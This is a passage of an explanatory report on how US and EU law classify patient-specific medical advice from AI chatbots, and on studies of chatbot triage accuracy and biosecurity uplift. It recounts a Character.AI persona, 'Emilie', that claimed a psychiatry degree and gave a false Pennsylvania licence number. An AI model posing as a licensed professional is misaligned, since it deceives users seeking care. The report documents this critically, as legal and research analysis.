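The agency also changed its reason for objecting to software for time-critical decisions. In 2022 it said such software fell outside the category of recommendations, and it now says the software fails independent review. The new reason fits the reasoning about automation bias better, but Covington observes that the overall approach is the same. The January 29 text replaced one issued on January 6, and its only listed change was to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions.

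### The same recommendation, sent to the patient

The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA holds that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is software that calculates an insulin dose for someone with diabetes from their carbohydrate intake, blood glucose and expected exercise.

However, the FDA doesn't enforce device rules against all such software, and two other policies determine which consumer products it regulates in practice. One is the *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, whose 2022 edition comes close to distinguishing general knowledge from individualized inference. Under this policy, an electronic medical textbook with ordinary text search isn't a device. Patient education software isn't a device either, even if it filters reference material to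 suit a patient's characteristics, as long as it doesn't perform a clinical assessment. The FDA focuses its oversight on software that performs "patient-specific analysis" and provides a patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation. It is lenient towards some simpler tools that may be devices but pose little risk, such as a symptom checklist that lists possible conditions and advises on when to see a doctor.

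An app could show Joan a page about NSAIDs because she has ticked "kidney disease" and still count as patient education. If it told her to skip ibuprofen tablets and try a gel, it would be recommending a treatment. But if it showed only kidney patients a page headed "People with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen tablets," Joan would learn almost the same thing as she would from the recommendation. The policy doesn't define the point at which filtering information becomes recommending treatment.

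The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) applies to low-risk products based on their intended use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, without any connection to diagnosing or treating disease, isn't a device. If the software relates a healthy lifestyle to reducing the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. A sleep app may therefore analyze a year of a user's movements and set a personal bedtime without becoming a device. An app that gives every adult with arthritis the same ibuprofen schedule doesn't qualify for the wellness policy, even though it has far less information about each user.

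### The European test of benefit to individual patients

European law has no similar exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can review. Like American law, it starts from the manufacturer's intention, defining a medical device as a product, which may be software, intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment (Regulation 2017/745). The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, explains how to apply this definition in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. Under this guidance, software is a device only if it does more than store, transmit or simply search data, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. Medical atlases, scientific literature and generic treatment pathways do not meet these conditions, nor does software that only aggregates data about a population.

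The Court of Justice of the European Union had drawn a similar distinction in *Snitem* (2017), under an older directive. Philips sold software that helped doctors prescribe drugs in intensive care and anaesthesia. France required a national certificate for prescribing software, but Philips and Snitem, a French trade association, objected that the product already carried the CE mark, which shows that a device meets European requirements. The court held that software is a medical device if it uses patient-specific data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act on the body. It contrasted this with software that merely shows a doctor the contraindications in the manufacturer's leaflet. The test applies to each function separately, so one program can contain both a medical device and a reference tool that isn't regulated as one.

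Under *Snitem*, the system that warns Joan's doctor about lisinopril is a medical device, but in the United States it usually isn't. In European law, the deciding factor is whether the software applies the leaflet's general information to Joan, whoever receives the result. In American law, it also matters who receives the result and whether they can check it.

| Software | United States | European Union |
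|---|---|---|
| A searchable copy of ibuprofen's label | Not a device | Not a device |
| A warning to Joan's doctor, based on her medication list | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis | A device |
| A recommendation to Joan to avoid ibuprofen, based on her records | A device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules | A device |
| A personal bedtime for Joan, for general wellbeing | Not a device if low-risk | Not a device |

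Individualization brings software under the European regulation, and Rule 11 then determines how much scrutiny it gets, based on the harm a bad decision could cause. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which means that an independent organization must assess it before sale. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. As worded, the rule doesn't lower the class when a doctor can review the output. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 so that more software would fall into the lower classes.

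### General chatbots and ChatGPT Health

A general chatbot can serve as a textbook, a symptom checker and a prescribing aid in one conversation. It stays outside device law mainly because of its intended purpose. The preamble to the European regulation excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in health care. An American company that sells a chatbot for writing, coding and conversation can likewise argue that the product isn't intended to treat disease. If Joan asks such a chatbot about her knee, the answer can take account of everything she has typed without making the chatbot a device. But if a company builds an app on the same model and advertises that it tells kidney patients which painkillers to take, the company has given the app a medical purpose.

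ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. OpenAI introduced it in January 2026, a day after the first version of the new FDA guidance. It is a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI said it could help users understand test results, prepare for appointments and plan diet and exercise, but wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Explaining what Joan's eGFR means is education, and a walking plan is general wellness. But if the product reads her kidney results and medication list and advises her against ibuprofen, it performs the patient-specific analysis on which the FDA focuses its oversight. In Europe, it would be compared with the Philips software in *Snitem*. At launch, OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

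Access to records can also be evidence of the maker's intention. When Joan types her diagnosis into an ordinary chatbot, the company can say that it built the product for other uses. A company that connects its product to hospital records has designed it to use details about individual patients. That makes a medical purpose easier to infer, though it doesn't prove one, since people also want help with insurance forms and appointment notes.

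OpenAI's statement about diagnosis and treatment is evidence of its intent, but not conclusive. The FDA looks for objective intent, which it can infer from a product's advertising, design and circumstances of sale as well as from a disclaimer. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to the fitness wearable maker WHOOP, which had described its blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. The agency said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. Its 2026 wellness policy later allowed some such features.

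European law defines a product's intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, so a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel a medical claim in an advertisement. A consistently non-medical purpose does matter, however. In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a system for recording signals from the human brain isn't a medical device if its manufacturer doesn't intend it for medical use. Both legal systems focus on the manufacturer's intent, and neither makes a disclaimer's effect depend on whether users who read it rely less on the answers.

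When the January guidance came out, FDA commissioner Marty Makary told Fox Business that software could operate without FDA regulation if it simply provided information. The guidance does not make this distinction for chatbots. It mentions AI only in passing, as one of the methods a developer might have to describe, and Covington notes that it contains no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers.

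On August 18, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper as sorting devices by how independently they act and how consequential a wrong output would be. Neither criterion measures how closely the output is tailored to the patient. A device that suggested a personal stretching routine to a patient would presumably score low on both, while one that ordered the patient a prescription without a doctor would score high.

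The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to keep software that isn't legally a device out of the scheme. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and device companies sent in hundreds of comments. In the United States, states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices capable of performing a doctor's duties.

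### State rules and a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist

Several states have written a role for clinicians into their own AI rules. A California law in force since 2025, AB 3030, requires hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy with clients and allows it to draft treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Like the FDA's exemption, both laws rely on a professional to check patient-specific output.

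Another California law, AB 489, instead targets false credentials. Since January 2026, it has prohibited companies from developing or deploying AI systems that use titles or phrases implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot could still give Joan a detailed, personal answer about ibuprofen, as long as it didn't imply that the answer came from a licensed professional, for example by signing it "Dr. Patel."

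Pennsylvania is relying on a much older kind of law, its Medical Practice Act, against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create characters and chat with them. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry," and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, the service had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie.

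The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help him, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a British registration in psychiatry. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a number that was not a valid licence to practise medicine.

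The exchange had begun to move from general facts about depression to a conclusion about one man, but the complaint focuses on the title and the licence. Pennsylvania's Act forbids an unlicensed person to practise medicine, purport to practise it or present themselves as authorized to practise it. The state argues that the character's use of the title "psychiatrist" and the false licence number each violated the Act. It doesn't allege that the chatbot gave bad advice, and the Act doesn't require proof of injury. A textbook passage on depression would raise the same problem if a character introduced it with a false licence number. After *Chiles*, a case based on the licence claims is also probably less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than one based on the advice, because false claims to a licence have weaker free-speech protection.

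The company declined to comment on the lawsuit but pointed to its disclaimers (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator*). These tell users that characters aren't real people, that everything they say is fiction and that users shouldn't rely on them for professional advice. This defence has some force on a site full of invented characters, where few users would think that a wizard could cast spells. It is weaker for Emilie, because the investigator asked directly about a licence and the chatbot gave a specific, believable answer that contradicted the general notice.

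The case may not produce a ruling on that point soon. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12. A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a state's action to enforce its licensing laws. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later a coalition of state attorneys general set out conditions they want any buyer to meet, including removing characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys. Their notice still described Pennsylvania's claim as an allegation. On November 4 the bankruptcy court approved procedures for selling the business, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer that accepted the states' conditions could remove Emilie before a judge decided whether the disclaimers were enough.

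Private lawsuits against OpenAI focus more on the advice itself. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a plaintiff who alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that dangerous and inaccurate answers led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. To decide whether those answers caused the pastor's injury, a court would have to examine what ChatGPT told him and whether he relied on it. Pennsylvania does not have to prove either point in its case about Emilie.

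## Whether fitting medical answers to the person makes them safer

A medical answer based on Joan Pritchard's details can go wrong in three ways. The general knowledge behind it may be false, for example if a chatbot treats ibuprofen as harmless to the kidneys. Her details may be wrong or incomplete, perhaps because she forgot to mention her kidney disease. Or the chatbot may combine correct knowledge and correct details badly, acknowledging her kidney disease and then telling her she can take six ibuprofen tablets a day. Asking Joan more questions helps only if the problem is in her details.

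Medical exam questions, a common test for chatbots, show little about how missing details affect a chatbot's answers, because the examiner has already put the relevant facts in the question. To learn what happens when patients choose which facts to mention, researchers have to test people and chatbots together.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each participant received one or two of ten written cases, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind that choice.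 Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave each model the whole case directly, without a participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole case | Chose the right action, given the whole case | Named a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
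| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Much of the loss came after the chatbot had given a correct suggestion. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole case and in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants included one in their final answers only about half as often as the chatbots named one in conversation. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were not much good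 at picking out the right suggestions.

Missing details explain part of the drop from 95% to 69% described earlier. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out facts needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. But the chatbots also mishandled facts they were given. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

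Better information about each person would have helped less with the advice about what to do. Even with the whole case, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so many of those errors must have come from their general knowledge or how they applied it.

The participants were acting out written cases, without a real patient's pain or fear, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better when given the whole case, but the trial gives little reason to assume that their users would improve as much, because the models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores did not predict which cases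 people would find hard.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it can advise users on how soon to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it triages patients, or sorts them by urgency. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. In each of the 960 resulting answers, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency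 department now.

In cases with one correct level, it chose too low a level in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%). It chose too high a level in 83 of 128 answers about patients who could have stayed at home (64.8%), though it sent none of them to the emergency department. It did much better at the levels in between, where it was correct in 93.0% of answers about patients who could wait weeks and 76.9% of answers about those who needed to see a doctor within two days.

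The emergency figure covers only asthma attacks, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health recognized the emergency in all 128 answers.

The model's explanations suggest that it made a different kind of error in each condition, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. In the asthma case with test results, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well," then discounted the sign, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It interpreted the test result correctly but seems to have combined it badly with the other facts of the case. In the ketoacidosis case, it identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis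 but didn't treat it as an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the model confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar, which would be an error of general knowledge.

More details usually helped. Adding the test results and other findings raised accuracy across all levels of care from 54.6% to 77.9%. For a 24-year-old with a sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 13 of 16 answers based on symptoms alone, but in none when it was also told of a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count. The findings did not help in emergencies, where it recommended too low a level of care in 56.2% of answers with them and 46.9% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

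An accurate but irrelevant fact could do harm. A 27-year-old patient had been having suicidal thoughts and had considered taking a lot of pills. When the message gave only symptoms and history, all 16 answers came with a banner linking to a crisis line. When it also included normal blood tests, none had the banner, although normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of answers with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of those recommendations stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

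Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that three general-purpose models assigned different urgency to the same headache, blurred vision and nausea when only the patient's gender changed. These symptoms were urgent whatever the cause, even though a doctor might reasonably suspect different causes in a man and a woman.

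### OpenAI's reply and a second look at the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." The company also told Medical Economics that it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It said that only a limited number of people could use the product and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

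The test did forbid clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such rules affected the result. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region, so they gave 60 of the original messages to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models chose too low a level for the four emergency messages 17% of the time. That rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when the models answered the rewritten messages with a single letter.

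The free answers explain much of the difference. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The scoring counted only the main recommendation, so it usually recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" and marked it wrong. A physician on the research team reviewed two such answers and considered them safe. Format could also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free answers and in none of the 25 answers limited to a letter.

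The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real patients in an emergency. But the objection doesn't show that the product is safe. A patient told to go to hospital if their ketones are high still has to work out whether that applies to them, and many people in the Oxford trial failed to use correct suggestions. Neither triage study observed a patient reading the advice and deciding what to do.

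Tests of other recent models have the same limitation. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its 150 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each model's 50 answers about high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

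*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) better isolates the source of the error because every message contained all the clinical facts needed to judge its urgency. The chatbots still underestimated the urgency of 23 emergencies, so missing details did not cause these errors. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 answers and in 95.6% of all the answers they rated, so users could not have relied on stated confidence to identify the wrong ones.

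### A correct answer for the wrong reader

A general answer can be accurate and still harm a particular reader. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduces a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for answers safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. It gives the example of a user who asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The correct figure is a useful warning for most people, but a reader with depression might use it to plan an overdose.

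Here the user's details don't change the general fact, but they do affect whether the chatbot should state it. Under the benchmark's definition, a safe model recognizes the risk and refuses. This is a crude remedy because many people with depression also have trouble sleeping and want to take their pills safely, and because the definition doesn't require the model to offer help to someone in danger.

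Researchers can measure how much the reader matters by keeping an answer the same and changing what the evaluator knows about the reader. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, did this with health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based general questions on Reddit posts and paid people with professional experience in healthcare or finance to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, low income and little social support. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

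Without information about the user, o3 rated the answers at about 5, or "safe." It rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe," for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed the same or rose slightly. A single safety score can therefore fail to show a problem that affects only some users.

The size of the fall is less certain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers, and a model may lower its rating simply because a profile describes someone in difficulty. A score of 3 also doesn't mean that any particular share of vulnerable clients would come to harm.

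In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question and collected new answers. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower than when o3 judged the answers without the profile. It made little difference whether the facts were those users said they would mention or those professionals considered most relevant, because the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, the lists of five shared 4.5 facts on average. This overlap looks more encouraging than the incomplete messages in the Oxford trial, but these users ranked broad categories such as age and income, and what people say they would disclose may differ from what they type when ill.

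*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how information about the user affects a model's answers. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios across seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, such as the user's age, emotional state and history of self-harm. Six models answered each question with and without the profile, and a judge that always had the profile rated every answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4o did most of the judging. On a sample of 350 cases, its ratings correlated closely with those of human raters (*r* = 0.92).

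The average score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether it is selfish to want everything to stop sometimes. A reply that it isn't selfish to want a pause might comfort a 27-year-old who is joking about work, but a 19-year-old who is considering suicide might take it as permission.

Part of that rise follows from how PENGUIN defines safety. The score is the average of three ratings, for sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances. A model can hardly do well on fit without knowing the circumstances, so providing them may raise its score even when the advice is no less likely to cause harm. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) shows the same problem in a test of eight models that answer questions about images. Without the user's background, the models scored close to the minimum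 for personalization and for reasoning that linked the user's situation to the danger. They did somewhat better at judging how serious the visible hazard was, and knowing the background made less difference to that score.

### A tailored answer with a fact missing

The profiles in these benchmarks are accurate, but real users make mistakes and leave things out, and then tailoring can make an answer worse. The ketoacidosis patient in the ChatGPT Health study is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty, urinates often and feels sick, but can keep down sips of fluid. Suppose he types all of this except the diabetes, because he has had it since childhood and thinks he has caught a stomach bug. Unless the chatbot has a record of the diabetes from an earlier conversation, it might tell him to rest, take small sips and see a doctor if he isn't better in two days. That could be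 reasonable advice for a healthy 23-year-old with a stomach bug, but this patient needs to go to hospital and could die if he follows it.

A leaflet might have served him better. Its author couldn't know who would read it, and so would have had good reason to include a warning for people with diabetes, just as the label on Joan's ibuprofen has one for people with kidney disease. A chatbot that fits its answer to one reader tends to drop warnings that don't seem to apply. This makes the answer shorter and clearer, but the reader loses a chance to notice that he left out a relevant fact.

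The chatbot could keep the important warnings, as in the triage experiment, where 60% of the free answers made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't yet have. It could also ask the user for the missing information. Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses which attributes to ask about and when it has enough information to stop. It asked an average of 2.7 questions per user and raised safety scores by 31.6%, although the users were simulated and their answers came from the profiles.

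Real people seem willing to answer such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two chatbots in random order, without telling them which was which. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version Google had trained to ask for relevant details. Participants found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. But the study measured users' opinions of the conversations and did not check whether they ended up with a more accurate idea of what was wrong or a better plan for what to do about it.

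## How biosecurity trials measure practical help beyond available information

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from releasing dangerous organisms, deliberately or by accident. Biosecurity researchers test chatbots much as the Oxford researchers tested medical ones, by observing what people can do with a model's help. Unlike in the medical tests, a user's success in these trials represents something researchers want to prevent.

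Scientists publish their methods, so much of the general knowledge is already public. But a published method describes an experiment that worked, and doesn't explain why a particular technician's cell cultures keep dying on the third day. An experienced colleague could give her individualized help by looking at her cultures, asking what she did and suggesting the most likely mistake.

The colleague also has tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Someone who has only read about a dangerous experiment probably can't carry it out, which many people find reassuring. Biosecurity researchers worry more about chatbots troubleshooting experiments than about chatbots reciting facts, because a chatbot that could stand in for the colleague would make already published facts more dangerous.

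In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, inexperience is a weak defence against misuse, with or without chatbots.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

To measure uplift, or how much a model adds to what people can do with other available resources, researchers usually give one group a model and the internet, and another group the internet alone. If *p*₁ is the share of the first group that succeeds and *p*₀ is the share of the second, there are two ways to compare them:

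difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

The ratio of two success rates and the difference between them can give very different impressions of a model's effect. Suppose 10,000 people attempt something, and a model raises their chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. The ratio is 4, but the model adds only three expected successes. If it raised the chance from 50% to 51%, the ratio would be just 1.02, but the model would add 100 expected successes. Estimating harm requires the difference and the number of people trying. A ratio is useful mainly when nobody knows the starting rate.

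Counterfactual impact applies the same idea to a single answer. It is the difference the answer makes, given what the person could have found or done without it. An answer that repeats a textbook page word for word has almost no counterfactual impact for someone who owns the textbook.

Both measures depend on what counts as "without it," and that changes over time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. On that comparison, a dangerous answer from Beam makes no difference if Kimi K3 would have given it too. This is a sensible way to judge the risk added by a single release, but it could make a whole series of releases look harmless if each is compared only with the last. The developers concluded that neither model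 offers novices material uplift, but the trial is weak evidence for this because its sample was small and included a large outlier.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research group Active Site invited 153 people with little laboratory experience to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet with its AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges.

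Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and nobody showed them how to use the equipment. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main test was whether they could complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that stood in for a dangerous one.

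Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. Only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models having cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

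Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. A panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The separate tasks give a fuller picture:

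| Task | Difference, in percentage points | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing virus | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

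The results for measuring liquids and measuring RNA show why it matters whether success rates are compared by difference or by ratio. The difference between the two groups is nearly the same for both tasks, but the ratios are far apart because most people in both groups could measure liquids and few could measure RNA.

Models probably helped most with growing cells, where 53 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding the others weakens the benefit of random assignment. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

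Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

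Models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help that was seldom enough for them to finish. An unfinished experiment harms nobody, but a real attacker could continue past eight weeks, so how much this help matters for security depends on whether novices would have finished with more time.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar result. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a human protein, a routine laboratory exercise, some with a reasoning model and others with only the internet. Those with the model did somewhat better, but with only ten people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

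### Four times as accurate at a computer

Novices gained far more from models when the tasks were done entirely on a computer than when they involved hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Specialists had attempted four of the sets without models, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

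This study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with models or without. The participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. These limitations are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap, but the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that the gap is large.

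One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses and often includes images. A typical question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing on ten statements would be right about once in 1,024 tries. This format helps to explain why specialists average only 22.1%, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and internet access. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. That result dates from early 2025, before the Active Site trial began, and o3 was one of the models the trial's participants could use.

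### Why question scores and laboratory results diverge

A model that outscores 94% of virologists on a test may still not help a beginner. As in medical exams, the questions already include the relevant details, here chosen by an expert who knows the right technical terms. A beginner with a failing experiment may not know those terms or which details matter.

Novices also have trouble judging the answers they get. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognize incorrect advice or work out what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem even in tasks done on a computer, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, much as in the Oxford trial.

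Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show manual techniques that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became somewhat less confident in them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the results. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow cells, the sort of task experts thought novices could learn only from a mentor. Assembling DNA depends more on written analysis, because it begins with working out which fragments and materials to use, but the models didn't help with it. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests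 were no more likely to be correct.

SecureBio and the research institute RAND have since reexamined the transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with Jon Sanders, 2026) concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Since wrong answers, and not only a lack of manual skill, held the novices back, a trial with current models could find more uplift. How much more is hard to say, because a novice must still ask the right question and carry out the answer.

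### Tailoring as an untested ingredient

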